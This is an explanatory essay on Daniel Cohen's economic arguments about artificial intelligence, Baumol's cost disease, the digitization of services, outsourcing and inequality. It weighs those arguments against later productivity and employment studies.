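# Daniel Cohen on artificial intelligence, automation and the future of work

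## Why Cohen thought services would be digitized

Daniel Cohen (1953–2023) was a French economist who argued that the main economic effect of digital technology, including artificial intelligence, is to let services grow as factories once did, by removing the need for provider and recipient to meet. Born in Tunis, he studied at the École normale supérieure in Paris, qualified as a mathematics teacher in 1976, and made his name as a researcher with work on public debt. He founded the École's economics department in the 1990s, according to *Hommage à Daniel Cohen (1953-2023)*, a 2023 tribute from the French national library (BnF). He founded the Paris School of Economics with Thomas Piketty in 2006 and was its president from 2021 until his death on 20 August 2023 (Paris School of Economics, 2023).

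Cohen developed the argument over some fifteen years. An early form appears in *Trois leçons* (2006), his short book on post-industrial society. *Le Monde est clos et le désir infini* (2015), translated as *The Infinite Desire for Growth* (2018), is about why modern societies want growth at all. The digital part appears in a 2018 book, translated as *The Inglorious Years* (2021), and again in *Homo numericus* (2022), published in English by Polity in 2024. His most orderly statement of the argument is an article he wrote for Project Syndicate in 2021, which Diplomatic Courier ran on 3 January 2022. The books digress more, and Neil Jordan, in his review of *Homo Numericus*, called the approach "impressionistic" and was left wondering until the final chapter what the central argument was.

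*Homo numericus* was the bestseller of the French autumn season of 2022, according to Agenda Culturel. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that November, so Cohen wrote these books before millions of people were using a chatbot. When he writes about artificial intelligence in them, he has in mind programs that sort job applications, recommend films or read medical data, along with a good deal of science fiction.

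### Fourastié's hope

Cohen returned repeatedly to *The Great Hope of the Twentieth Century*, a 1948 book by the French economist Jean Fourastié. Fourastié divided history by what people work on. Peasants work the soil and factory workers work matter. In the coming service society, he expected people to work on one another, in education, health and leisure, while machines did the rest. He also expected half or even three-quarters of the population to receive higher education. Léon Blum, France's first socialist prime minister, reviewed the book enthusiastically.

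Fourastié also thought that economic growth would stop, and he accepted it. Growth would stop because of what Cohen, borrowing an English term, called face-to-face work, whose product is time spent with another person. A nurse who sells time at the bedside cannot sell more hours than the day contains. Cohen described the resulting world to ProMarket as one in which I look after you, you look after my mother, and she looks after your sister. He called it "a wonderful premise" and thought it was close to what young people in the 1960s had wanted.

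Even in 2006, Cohen did not think it had come true. He wrote in *Trois leçons* that employment had moved into services, but objects had not gone away. They cost less to make, but their volume kept growing and people still had to carry and repair them. More and more employees complained of physical pain and heavy loads. His later writing can obscure this point because he sometimes uses "services" for all work outside farms and factories, and sometimes only for work that requires meeting someone in person. Warehouse work is a service only in the first sense, while his argument about growth fits the second much better.

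### The cost disease

In the 1960s, the American economists William Baumol and William Bowen studied the finances of the performing arts for the Ford Foundation. They explained why face-to-face services are so hard to make more productive and how this affects their price. Gray (2018) defines the cost disease they identified as the tendency of costs and prices to rise in sectors that cannot easily adopt new technology, relative to sectors that can. In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967), Baumol extended the idea from the performing arts to the whole economy.

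In an invented example, a factory worker earns €20 an hour and makes ten lamps in that hour, so each lamp costs €2 in labour. A nurse also earns €20 an hour and spends the hour with one patient. Output per worker in industry then doubles in 15 years. That is growth of about 4.7% a year, which matches the pace at which Cohen says earnings grew in the industrial world of the 1950s and 1960s. The factory worker now makes twenty lamps an hour and earns €40, so a lamp still costs €2 in labour. The hospital must pay the nurse about €40 as well or lose her to the factory, but she still sees only one patient an hour. Her visit now costs as much as twenty lamps, up from ten.

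The drag on growth comes from the same source. Suppose, again only for illustration, that industry makes up 20% of the economy and that productivity in the other 80% stands still. Output per worker in the whole economy then grows by 0.20 × 4.7%, or about 0.9% a year, and needs more than 70 years to double instead of 15. If industry shrinks to 10%, growth falls below 0.5%. Cohen had a figure of that order in mind: in 2006 he cited a report in *The Economist* that industry's share of American jobs had dropped under 10%, and that the share of people who actually made things might be half of that. (Shares of jobs and shares of output differ, but they have moved in the same direction.)

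Cohen wrote in the Diplomatic Courier article that people in face-to-face work could never double their earnings every 15 years by working more. This needs a correction, because the nurse in the example did double her earnings without working more, which is exactly the hospital's problem. She cannot, however, double what her earnings buy in that time. If four-fifths of her spending goes on services, and their prices rise as fast as her wage, her purchasing power grows by the same 0.9% a year as the economy. The "wage stagnation" that Cohen foresaw in *The Inglorious Years* therefore depends on nearly everyone working in services and mostly buying services. A nurse in the France of 1960, when factories were a large part of the economy, was in a different position.

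Cohen had already agreed with Baumol in *The Infinite Desire for Growth*. A reviewer for the IMF (2018) credited the book with showing how a fully automated goods sector, paired with very inefficient services, slows the whole economy and widens inequality. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* (2023) discusses two complications of the model. The productivity of services is hard to measure, and many services are sold to other firms rather than to consumers. A doctor who cures more people in the same number of consultations has become more productive, but a count of consultations doesn't show it. When an engineering office improves a little, the factories that buy its designs improve too. This second complication hardly applies to bedside nursing, the sort of work Cohen worried about.

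### Turning people into data

In Cohen's account, services lacked economies of scale, meaning that the cost per client did not fall as the number of clients rose. He had long been interested in this subject. Adam Smith reasoned that if killing a beaver takes twice as much labour as killing a deer, a beaver will be worth two deer. Cohen observed in *Trois leçons* that software is different, because the first copy is expensive and the rest cost little or nothing. He gave medicines and films as other examples. The hard part of making a medicine is finding the molecule, and the money for a film goes into shooting and editing, with hardly any spent on the print.

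In 2006, however, Cohen distinguished this kind of work from face-to-face work. A drug's formula belonged to the first kind, while the doctor who listens to the patient's chest and prescribes the drug belonged to the second. He treated the two as complementary halves of the post-industrial economy. In his later books, he expected digital technology to move the doctor's work into the first category. "You want one guy to be able to have a 1,000 clients," he told ProMarket, and he said the same applied to doctors. He called this the industrialization of services, a phrase that is also a heading in the third chapter of *Homo numericus*.

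Film and television had done something similar for actors long before. But a film is the same for everyone in the audience, while a patient wants treatment for her own illness. A doctor learns what is wrong by being in the room with her. A program serving a million patients one by one needs that knowledge in another form. Cohen argued that people must therefore first become "data sets", records of their health or their desires that software can act on. His example was the watch that analyses its wearer's vital signs and sends them to an algorithm, which produces advice for that wearer alone. Digitizing people in this way makes each case something a machine can handle, roughly as standard parts did for factories.

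Digitizing a service can greatly reduce its cost per customer. A health program might cost €10 million to build and €1 for each patient it serves (the figures are again illustrative). The total cost per patient would be €10,001 with 1,000 patients, but €11 with a million. The nurse from the earlier example costs €40 per patient whether she works for a small clinic or a national health service. The program becomes cheaper than the nurse at about 256,000 patients, and its cost per patient keeps falling as more people use it. This is the "virtuous cycle" of Cohen's article, in which more customers make for a stronger business, and it helps explain why he associated digital services with a few enormous companies.

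The calculation depends on that €1. If a nurse has to spend ten minutes checking the program's recommendation, at €40 an hour, the check adds almost €7 per patient, however many patients there are. The calculation also assumes that the program's advice is worth as much as the nurse's visit. Cohen did not quantify either point. Firms can have reason to digitize services whether or not services have become more productive.

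### A film and a lockdown

Cohen told ProMarket that Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), in which a lonely man falls in love with an operating system, had been "a defining moment" in his understanding of what he was trying to write. He saw two steps in the story. First, the film makes it believable that a person could love a program, partly because the program knows so much about him. Then the program turns out to be carrying on the same romance with many others. Cohen put the number at several million in his article, but in the film it is 641. The second step was the one that interested him as an economist. He said that if every lonely person needed a separate robot, the robot would cost as much as a human companion, whereas using one robot for a thousand people is "cost cutting".

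The film illustrates economies of scale very well, because love is one of the last services anyone would expect to see mass-produced. It is weaker as evidence, since a screenwriter can simply decide that the customer is satisfied. The hero is also badly hurt when he learns about the other customers, which suggests that scale itself spoils some services.

The Covid-19 lockdowns, which came after Cohen had written *The Inglorious Years*, gave him something closer to a test of his idea that services would be digitized. Governments closed restaurants, cafés and concert halls, in some countries for over a year, and people worked, shopped, saw doctors and entertained themselves through screens. Amazon, Apple and Netflix rose steeply in value. Cohen called it "a full-scale experiment" in which the dominant digital firms had been able to try out replacing the physical world with the virtual one.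 He told ProMarket that companies like Zoom and Netflix did well because their products "were designed to avoid meeting face to face". Atana (2026), reviewing Cohen's later book *Homo numericus*, reports his view that the pandemic made digital society more tempting and showed that people could work and teach remotely.

The lockdown may have made Cohen more confident about growth. The publisher's summary of *The Infinite Desire for Growth* had called the expectation of growth "no longer realistic", and Baudelot (2019), in *An Economist Sounds the Alarm*, read the French original of *The Inglorious Years* as describing a future with a severe lack of growth and jobs. But in his 2021 article, Cohen wrote that the lockdown had made it clear that growth "once again becomes possible online".

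The lockdowns did not clearly support Cohen's larger claim, which requires software to replace the provider's time as well as the shared room. Zoom and Netflix both let people avoid meeting in person, but only Netflix has the economies of scale that Cohen's argument needs. A million households can watch one series, while a doctor on a video call still sees one patient at a time. The call mostly saves the patient the journey and the wait. The nurse in the example would still cost €40 an hour by video. The lockdowns also did not show that people preferred virtual services, because the law had closed the in-person ones. Total output fell in most countries in 2020, even as the technology companies gained. The lockdowns did establish that a surprising amount of service work can survive without physical presence, at least for a while.

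### Is growth a necessity?

Fourastié could be content with a service society without growth, but Cohen thought modern societies could not. He told ProMarket that without growth "people are unhappy" and "capitalism does not deliver profit". This view connects his account of slow growth to his prediction about digital technology.

The claim about profit, the more economic of the two, is too strong. An economy that produces €100 a year, pays €70 in wages and keeps €30 as profit after replacing its worn-out machines can do exactly the same next year. Growth becomes necessary if profits are to keep rising without anyone's wages falling. Owners can also gain when growth is slow, as they did in Cohen's own account. In Baudelot's summary of it, growth faltered in the 1970s, shareholders took back control in the 1980s and made firms cut costs, and the share of national income going to the richest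 1% rose from 10% to 20%. Debts and pensions are a better argument for needing growth, because they are harder to pay when incomes stand still. But people agreed to them expecting growth, and could in principle agree to different terms.

Unhappiness is a serious reason, but a political one. Baudelot writes in his account of the book that factory work was hard and demanded obedience, but steadily rising purchasing power made it bearable and led people to support capitalism. The IMF's *Happiness When Growth Is Weak* (2018) connects Cohen's view with the Easterlin paradox, the finding that greater wealth does not make people happier. People can believe that it will while growth is fast, but they lose that belief when growth is weak. Cohen dated the craving for growth to the scientific revolution of the seventeenth century, when material progress began to replace religion. The Paris School of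 Economics' summary of his last book, *Une brève histoire de l'économie*, describes growth as "the religion of the modern world". If that is right, the demand for growth is powerful, and voters may well punish governments that fail to meet it. But this demand comes from a historical belief, which an economist cannot derive from the cost disease.

Cohen also offered a different explanation of the digital turn, which he never quite reconciled with the first. The publisher's description of *Homo numericus* traces the digital revolution to the free-market shock of the 1980s, an attempt to extend the market in every direction. In passages translated in Agence Europe's *Homo numericus*, Cohen adds the counter-culture of the 1960s, with its dislike of hierarchy, and remarks that technologies amplify tendencies in society but "do not invent them". This account attributes the digital turn more to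 people's choices, some of them quite recent, and less to a general need for growth.

Much of the prediction holds without that need. When the nurse's wage was €20, the health program needed about 526,000 patients to undercut her. At €40 it needs 256,000. The cost disease makes human service more expensive relative to software every year, so a hospital manager or an insurer has a growing reason to buy the software even if nobody in the country cares about the growth rate. But this doesn't mean that services must be digitized. In the example, a visit from the nurse costs one hour of a worker's wages both at the start and 15 years later, so people whose pay has kept up can still afford her. Those whose pay has fallen behind cannot, unless someone else helps to pay, and *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* examines what could be done for them. Cohen told ProMarket that societies accept the trade of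 humanistic values for growth sometimes unconsciously and sometimes because they are obliged to. The cost disease makes that trade strongly tempting, but much less obligatory than he usually implied.

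## Whether AI makes services more productive, and what it leaves to people

In *Homo numericus*, Cohen argued that machines would take over work that needs heavy statistics, while people would keep work that needs common sense, above all in dealing with one another. Atana, who reviewed the Arabic edition, reports that Cohen's reason was the limits of deep learning, in which a program adjusts a huge number of internal settings until its answers fit its examples. It had made machines far more useful, but they still could not give meaning to what they handled as a person does.

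Cohen based this argument mostly on psychology. He agreed with the neurologist Antonio Damasio that Descartes was wrong to separate reason from feeling, because people need emotions to decide and act. He also agreed with Spinoza that body and mind are one and that desire governs people more than reason does. He thought most people were bad at statistics, since they assume causes too quickly and look for the explanation they would like. On this view, a machine lacks the body and the desires that people use to make decisions, but it is very good at the arithmetic they avoid.

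But explaining how people decide doesn't tell us what a machine can do. A navigation app can find the faster road without wanting to arrive anywhere. According to Neil Jordan's review, Cohen's book says artificial intelligence lacks meaning, concepts and something like wisdom. An employer can leave open whether a program has concepts, but she needs to know whether customers will accept its work and what it costs to correct its mistakes.

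*The Inglorious Years* made a more testable version of this claim. As Baudelot put it in the French original of his review, *Un économiste tire la sonnette d'alarme* (2018), people do better than robots once the work leaves a set protocol, because they are used to doing many things at once. That was a fair description of most customer-service chatbots in 2018, which followed a script and failed when the customer strayed from it. Current language models answer requests that nobody wrote a rule for, so the lack of a set protocol no longer protects a job the way it did.

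Cohen was not consistent about the personal side either. He delivered the manuscript of his last book in January 2023, a few weeks before he went into hospital, and never revised it. In it he discusses an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which a young woman brings back her dead husband as a program built from his messages. He called the idea "absolutely frightening and perfectly credible". Esther Duflo, his former student and a Nobel laureate in economics, likens that program to ChatGPT in her preface to the book, published in Portuguese as *Uma muito Breve História da Economia* (2025). If Cohen found it credible that a program could pass for someone's husband, his division of tasks makes more sense as a view of what people ought to keep than as a forecast of what machines will fail at.

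Common sense is also needed in work that doesn't involve dealing with people. An analyst who has to decide which of twenty results matters needs judgement, even though she works with data. Under Cohen's division, the machine would do a large part of her job. Even in such work, a machine can be useful without matching her. If she spends an hour repairing the machine's draft, and writing it herself would have taken four, she saves three hours.

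### The exposed jobs, and who answers for mistakes

According to Atana, Cohen thought machines threatened, or at least competed fiercely with, people who make first diagnoses or analyse symptoms, drive public transport, staff shops or sift job applications. These jobs all involve a good deal of taking in information and responding in one of a fairly limited number of ways, though they require different levels of skill, since a doctor needs many more years of training than a shop assistant. Cohen's discussion of these jobs is probably in the third chapter of *Homo numericus*, "Waiting for the Robots".

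Even so, whether a job can be automated depends as much on the setting as on the job itself. Line 14 of the Paris metro has run without drivers since 1998, long before deep learning, on a closed track with doors along the platform edge. Its engineers had removed most of the surprises that call for common sense. Streets are much harder, and driverless taxis could carry paying passengers in several American cities only after modern AI arrived.

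According to Duflo's preface, the prospect of going to a supermarket and finding nobody there gave Cohen the shivers, while the idea that robots might become as intelligent as people did not. The productivity gain from a shop without staff is partly an illusion, though. Baudelot notes that firms had been passing tasks such as bookings and paperwork to customers, with software to help. When a shopper spends five minutes scanning her own groceries, the shop sells more per paid hour, but she is doing the cashier's work, and official statistics don't count her time.

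Cohen also asked who bears the legal and moral responsibility when such a machine makes a mistake. Part of the legal answer has since become clearer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline had in effect suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal rejected this. A European Union directive of the same year makes the producers of defective software liable for injury, damaged property and lost data, without requiring the victim to prove negligence. The directive doesn't cover a job applicant whom a program wrongly rejects. The applicant would have to rely on other law, such as the rules against discrimination, and may never learn that a program was involved.

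Medicine is a harder case still, because it can be unclear who is responsible for an error. If a doctor follows a program's bad advice, she can blame the program, the hospital that bought it can blame her, and the patient has to work out whom to sue. As long as she is likely to be held responsible, she has good reason to check the advice, which takes time. The answer to Cohen's question about responsibility therefore directly affects how productive the software makes her.

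### Helping the doctor or replacing her

Economists call a machine a substitute if it does a worker's job in their place, and a complement if it makes the worker more productive. Cohen spoke of both. In an article for Diplomatic Courier, he described software that treats and advises "an unlimited number of clients", and he told ProMarket that AI would "end a big chunk of what the doctor used to do". But in *La santé ne devrait pas échapper à la politique du rabot*, a Le Quotidien du Médecin interview about his 2018 book, he described two possible futures. In the harsher one, patients treat themselves with an app and bypass the doctor. In the other, which he preferred and thought more likely for health care, doctors and nurses adopt the technology themselves and use its economies of scale to keep their position. He warned that they would have to act early and not leave their know-how to an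 app developer in Silicon Valley.

These statements are compatible, because a machine can replace a doctor in one task and so help her with the rest of her job. But they have very different consequences for growth. Suppose a consultation takes 20 minutes, of which the doctor spends 12 on test results, diagnosis and notes, and 8 talking with the patient. She sees three patients an hour. If software takes over the whole 12 minutes, she can see seven and a half. That gain equals 20 years of growth at the 4.7% a year that Cohen associated with the industrial age. If she needs four minutes per patient to check the software's work, she sees five patients an hour, and the gain shrinks to about 11 years' worth.

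Either way, the productivity gain happens only once. The eight minutes of conversation remain however good the software becomes, so her productivity then stops growing, as it had before, and the cost disease that applied across the economy now applies within the consultation.

Cohen's division of tasks conflicts with his account of growth. If people keep the work of dealing with other people, services get one large improvement in productivity and then growth slows again. Growth can continue only if software also takes over that work, which the division leaves to people. In her preface, Duflo calls the temptation for firms to go that far irresistible, because once machines have replaced people, better machines can in principle raise productivity forever. *An economist's call for a politics of global solidarity*, the Christian Century's review of *The Infinite Desire for Growth*, reports Cohen's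 earlier view that technology and automation would eventually halt the rise in income per head. One way that could happen is if the work of dealing with people is never automated.

### One task: customer support

The best-known study of a single service task is *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. They studied 5,172 customer-support agents who answered questions by text chat for a company that sells business software. The company gave some of them an AI assistant that suggested replies, which they could use, edit or ignore. Because the company introduced the assistant in stages, the economists could compare agents who had just received it with those still waiting for it. Access to the assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained about 30%. The best agents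 got only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

Answering a customer whose software has stopped working is the sort of task Cohen would have left to people, yet the assistant helped with the human side of it. Customers became more polite and asked less often to speak to a manager. The economists' explanation is that the model had learned from past chats how the strongest agents handled people, and passed their habits on to beginners. Cohen had treated statistics and common sense as separate kinds of work, but software can use statistics to learn a lot about tact from a few million conversations, whether or not it understands tact.

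Because the assistant was introduced in stages, the 15% figure is fairly trustworthy for that company, but it is harder to apply elsewhere. The assistant used a model from the GPT-3 generation, far weaker than today's, so a current version might well help more. The study also covers AI only as a complement to workers. An agent remained in every chat, so the study doesn't show what happens when a company removes the agent. A 15% gain is about three years of growth at Cohen's industrial pace, so a service would need a similar improvement every three years to match the pace of factories in the 1960s.

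### From tasks to finished work

A worker can do more of a task without the customer receiving much more. AI now writes a lot of code, but writing code is only one step in making a program that people use. Someone also has to decide what to build, test it and make sure it works with everything else, so a team that writes code faster soon has to wait for the other steps.

This is awkward for Cohen, because programming should be an easy service to make more productive. Programmers don't need to be with patients or students, and software already has the economies of scale that he wanted for services. But those economies depend on how many customers each product has. If AI makes programs cheaper to write and more of them compete for the same users, each program will cost less, but fewer people will share that cost. Makers of health apps could face this problem, since cheaper development does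 not create more patients. A 15% gain in one task therefore doesn't reliably predict the gain for the whole service.

### Whole economies

If AI were already industrializing services on a large scale, the effect should eventually appear in national productivity figures. The usual American measure is output per hour in the nonfarm business sector, which has grown by an average of about 2.1% a year since 1947. At that rate, output per hour doubles in about 33 years, rather than the 15 Cohen had in mind. Faster growth would not by itself prove that AI was responsible, because nobody knows how fast productivity would have grown without it, and a single year's figure also depends on the state of the economy.

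The measure is an even weaker guide to the services that Cohen's theory is about. The nonfarm business sector excludes government and nonprofit institutions that serve households, so it leaves out public schools and most American hospitals. In the national accounts, statisticians value public schools' output largely by what the schools cost to run. If a school district used software to teach the same pupils equally well with a tenth fewer teachers, its recorded output would fall along with its payroll. Britain's Office for National Statistics instead counts pupils and treatments and adjusts for quality, so a real improvement may show up in its figures.

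Better measurement would only partly satisfy Cohen, who considered productivity a poor measure of well-being where relationships are concerned, as Jordan's review of Cohen notes. A doctor who cuts her conversations with patients from eight minutes to four will look more productive in any statistic that counts consultations. Kireyev (2026), in *Souffrance de la croissance envolée*, reports that in Cohen's last book neither digitization nor artificial intelligence aligns production, jobs and well-being. This complaint is separate from the one about slow growth, and a productivity boom would not resolve it.

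### The case for larger gains

Economists who expect little from AI tend to multiply the share of work it will take over by the saving on that work. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Daron Acemoglu (2024) estimated that within ten years firms would find it worthwhile to use AI for a little under 5% of work, and that the cost of this work would fall by about a seventh. Together these imply that total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) would rise by about 0.7% over the whole decade. The method is sound, but the inputs are out of date because models have become far more capable and can take on much longer tasks, so 5% now looks low.

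Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula with different evidence and got a middle estimate of about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much. They also estimated that AI will add between 0.8 and 1.3 points a year for a decade if it speeds up growth as much as electricity and computers did.

Past technologies also give a reason for patience with the official figures. Factory owners who first bought electric motors often just put one where the steam engine had been, and gained little. The large gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson generalized this in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Firms first spend heavily on training and reorganization, most of which statisticians don't count as investment, so measured productivity can fall before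 it rises. Cohen would have had some sympathy for this argument. Baudelot reports that Cohen reminded people that the steam engine was meant for pumping water out of coal mines, and that nobody had trains in mind. The argument's weakness is that disappointing figures fit it nearly as well as good ones, at least for some years.

In *The Quiet Revolution in Services*, Rodrik argues that if a productivity revolution in services can last, rich and poor countries will be able to raise labour standards without giving up jobs. Yet even the hopeful forecasts fall short of the growth Cohen used as his comparison. American output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year in the decade or so before the pandemic. Adding Aghion and Bunel's highest figure would raise that to 2.8%, a rate at which output per hour doubles in 25 years.

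AI could do better than that by taking over the consultation, as Cohen feared, or by helping to design medicines, where he had seen economies of scale as early as *Trois leçons*. If AI helped chemists find a drug that prevented a common illness, millions of consultations would become unnecessary, and doctors could spend as long as they liked on the rest.

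## Who gains and who loses when work is reorganized

Cohen thought the United States economy had already become more productive without most of its workers earning much more, and he blamed the reorganization of companies before he blamed technology. He told ProMarket that the industrial order broke down in two phases. Starting in the 1980s, companies outsourced cleaning, security and similar work to cut costs. Digital technology then separated people whose work can reach any number of customers from people who serve customers one at a time.

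### The janitor leaves the company

Cohen used a janitor's pay to explain the first phase. In the old industrial firm, he said, a chief executive who took a 10% rise gave the janitor 10% too. Suppose, with invented figures, that the janitor earned €20,000 and the executive €400,000. If the executive's pay doubled, the janitor's would have risen to €40,000. Outsourcing, in which a company pays another firm to do work its own employees used to do, ended that rule. Contractors now bid against one another for the cleaning, and the janitor may end up on €18,600 while the executive still gets €800,000.

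Cohen went further and said that executives got their rises because they had cut the cost of the janitor. In a large company, the savings could cover such a rise. If 500 janitors each cost €1,400 less, the company saves €700,000 a year before the contractor's profit, more than the executive's extra €400,000. The 7% cut is at the top of the range that Arindrajit Dube and Ethan Kaplan (2010) estimated for American janitors in *Does Outsourcing Reduce Wages in the Low-Wage Service Occupations?* They estimated that guards lost 8–24%. Deborah Goldschmidt and Johannes Schmieder (2017) found in *The Rise of Domestic Outsourcing and the Evolution of the German Wage Structure* that pay in outsourced jobs in Germany fell by 10–15% compared with similar jobs that companies kept.

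The old rule was probably never as exact as Cohen made it out to be. Carola Frydman and Raven Saks (2010) found in *Executive Compensation* that the real pay of top American executives hardly rose between the late 1940s and the 1970s, while ordinary wages grew quickly. Janitors were most likely catching up with executives in those years, so the break was even sharper than he described.

In 2017 the journalist Neil Irwin compared two janitors in the New York Times, Gail Evans, who worked at Kodak in the 1980s, and a woman then cleaning at Apple. They earned about the same after inflation, as Fortune (2017) reported. But Evans was a Kodak employee. According to CleanLink's *Two Janitors Stories Illustrate Rising Inequality*, she had more than four weeks of paid holiday, help with college fees and a bonus every March, and when Kodak shut the building she cleaned, it found her a job cutting film.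 She later became the company's chief technology officer. The cleaner at Apple worked for a contractor, which had few jobs to offer her other than cleaning. Few of Kodak's janitors can have risen as far as Evans, but comparing only the two women's pay would miss most of what had changed.

### What the 85% refers to

Cohen told ProMarket that, according to a paper he thought he had quoted in his book, 85% of inequality arose between firms, and that inequality inside firms had if anything decreased. He almost certainly meant *Firming Up Inequality*, by Jae Song, David Price and colleagues (2015), or one of its later drafts. These economists matched American earnings records to employers, which let them split the spread of earnings into two parts:

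variance of all earnings = variance of firms' average pay + average variance within firms

Song and colleagues measured inequality by the variance of the logarithm of earnings, so that a 10% gap counts equally among the rich and the poor. In their first draft, nearly all of the increase in variance since 1982 came from gaps between firms. Their 2016 draft, which used records of nearly all workers rather than a one-sixteenth sample, gave a lower share. Between 1981 and 2013 the total variance rose by 0.19, of which 0.13 arose between firms and 0.06 within them. The between-firm share was therefore about two-thirds, as it is in the published version (2019). Among firms with fewer than 10,000 employees it was 84%, which is probably the number Cohen remembered.

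His figure therefore describes only the increase in inequality, and only in part of the economy. If the total spread in pay grows from 10 to 13 while the part between firms grows from 3 to 5, two-thirds of the rise is between firms, yet 8 of the 13 still lie within them. The American data are similar, with more than half of the spread in 2013 among people who shared an employer. Inequality within firms had also risen, most of all in very large companies like the one where Cohen's executive and janitor would have worked. According to the 2016 draft, workers in the middle of the pay scale at firms with over 10,000 employees earned 7% less than their counterparts in 1981, while the best-paid person earned 137% more.

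Even the correct figure doesn't measure the effect of outsourcing. Suppose a firm has 90 engineers earning €80,000 and 10 janitors earning €20,000, so average pay is €74,000. If the janitors move to a contractor on the same wage, the firm's average rises to €80,000. Inequality between firms has risen and inequality within them has fallen, although nobody's pay has changed. The published paper attributes the widening gap between firms to this kind of sorting, with high earners increasingly working alongside other high earners, but outsourcing is only one way that can happen. Goldschmidt and Schmieder estimate more directly that outsourcing cleaning, security and logistics work accounts for about 9% of the rise in German wage inequality since the 1980s. That is a large share for three kinds of work, but far less than Cohen's remark implied.

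### Work that scales and work that doesn't

In Baudelot's account, the winners of Cohen's second phase are "symbol manipulators", who design something once and can sell it many times. Netflix and Google, for example, can double their sales without doubling their staff. The losers do face-to-face work. Their numbers are growing, partly because people who lose industrial jobs end up in such work.

The janitor belongs in this group because she can't clean a thousand offices at once. She is an awkward fit, though, because she isn't providing time with another person, and she may prefer to work in an empty office.

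That alone wouldn't keep her poor. The nurse's wage kept pace with the factory worker's because a productive employer would otherwise have hired the nurse away. A software company that grows without hiring puts no such pressure on the cleaning contractor, so the second phase weakens the link between wages that the cost disease depends on. It also weakens Cohen's reason for expecting services to go digital, since a manager who can hire people cheaply gains less by using software instead.

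Competition from other workers can also push down the janitor's pay. In *Les temps ont changé*, a preface for the French statistical office's journal, Cohen (2019) described graduates who had to accept jobs below their qualifications and then competed with less educated people, whose pay fell.

Cohen was especially worried about workers in the middle of the pay scale. Economists use the term polarization when jobs increase at the top and bottom of the scale and decline in between. In Alain Bloëdt's *An interview with Daniel Cohen*, Cohen called people on average pay, such as middle managers, the biggest losers. During the twentieth century, white-collar workers had found refuge from hard, repetitive factory work in banks, insurance companies and government offices, but the digital revolution now threatened that refuge. He thought this also endangered democracy, because radical movements do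 well when the middle class loses its place.

### Impoverishing growth

In *Homo numericus*, Cohen wrote that the digital revolution brings impoverishing growth, which enriches the people at the top without limit and makes those below them poorer. Figures in his 2019 preface allow a rough check of this claim. He wrote that the poorer half of Americans received over 20% of national income in 1983 and 10% by the late 2010s. Income per person rose by roughly four-fifths over that period, so on his figures this half ended up slightly poorer, before taxes and benefits. In France, the income of the richest 1% grew by 2.2% a year from 1983 to 2014 and nearly doubled. The income of the other 99% grew by a little under 1% a year, or about a third in total, so on average they became richer despite the unequal growth.

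The phrase fits better with the other losses Cohen had in mind. He wrote that the middle and working classes were losing confidence in themselves and in their future because they could no longer move up. He told ProMarket that the old company had been a community and that outsourcing removed the "glue" between its classes. Conversable Economist's *How Between-Firm Inequality Drives Economic and Social Inequality* (2017) describes how successful firms used to share some of their success with all their employees, and how some who started at the bottom could train their way into middle-class jobs. Song and colleagues add that people may learn from better-paid coworkers, in which case sorting the two groups into separate firms would hold back the lower-paid group's pay for years.

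Cohen connected this with politics and loneliness. According to Neil Jordan's summary of the book, Cohen argued that outsourcing had weakened working-class ties and that digital society then amplified the resulting isolation. The bookseller Schweitzer Online lists the book's next heading as "Working Class Suicide", probably a reference to Anne Case and Angus Deaton's research on deaths from suicide, drugs and alcohol among Americans without a degree. Those deaths began to rise in the late 1990s. Lost jobs and ties may well have contributed, but so did the surge in prescription opioids, and many countries that outsourced their cleaning had no comparable rise.

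### Two French critics

Juan Sebastián Carbonell, a sociologist of work, thinks polarization is the wrong description of what AI does. In *Un taylorisme augmenté* (2025), he argues that companies use AI to simplify and break up jobs at every skill level, much as Frederick Taylor's followers split factory work into short, timed movements. Jarrige's review, *Le travail au temps de l'IA*, gives the example of translators, who still have work but spend more of it correcting a machine's drafts.

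Carbonell and Cohen agree that services are becoming more like factories. They disagree about who suffers, since Carbonell's examples are translators, journalists and cancer doctors, skilled people whom Cohen might have expected to do well. They also disagree about the motive. Cohen thought societies digitized services because they needed growth, whereas Carbonell thinks employers want control over how people work. Carbonell's argument is hard to test with payroll data, because a translator who goes from writing translations to correcting them on the same salary does not change the figures. It is also too general, because a beginner who gets good suggestions from the same software may learn the job faster and be better off.

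Antonio Casilli, a sociologist at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, studies the people whose work makes AI programs function. Casilli (2023) expects AI to make employment more precarious rather than destroy it. He cites a TIME investigation that found Kenyan workers earned under $2 an hour helping to train ChatGPT. He also cites platforms where companies hire people for less than 15 minutes and pay them a few cents. These workers are in a similar position to the janitor, but with much shorter contracts. Cohen put outsourcing in the first phase and digital technology in the second, but in Casilli's account AI companies themselves depend on outsourcing.

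Casilli's evidence is a weaker objection to Cohen's economics. People label a set of medical images once, and a million patients can then use the program, so the labelling cost per patient falls as use grows. Moderation costs don't fall in the same way, because more users post more material for someone to check. AI companies have also begun to pay doctors, lawyers and programmers far higher rates to write and grade training material, so not all of this kind of work is badly paid any more.

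### Does AI hurt the middle?

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) looked for early signs that AI was harming workers, using records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Their main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do, then tracked employment by age group, starting before ChatGPT's release. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. A revision that November put the fall at 16%. Employment among the youngest software developers had fallen by nearly a fifth since late 2022, while employment among older people in the exposed occupations held steady or grew. The losses appeared in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate tasks, and pay hardly changed.

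The economists compared jobs within the same firm, so a bad year for a whole company can't explain the result. Causes that hit junior staff in particular are harder to rule out. For example, technology firms that hired heavily during the pandemic might have stopped recruiting graduates when interest rates rose, before dismissing anyone. But the pattern also held when the economists left out technology firms, which makes AI a likely part of the explanation.

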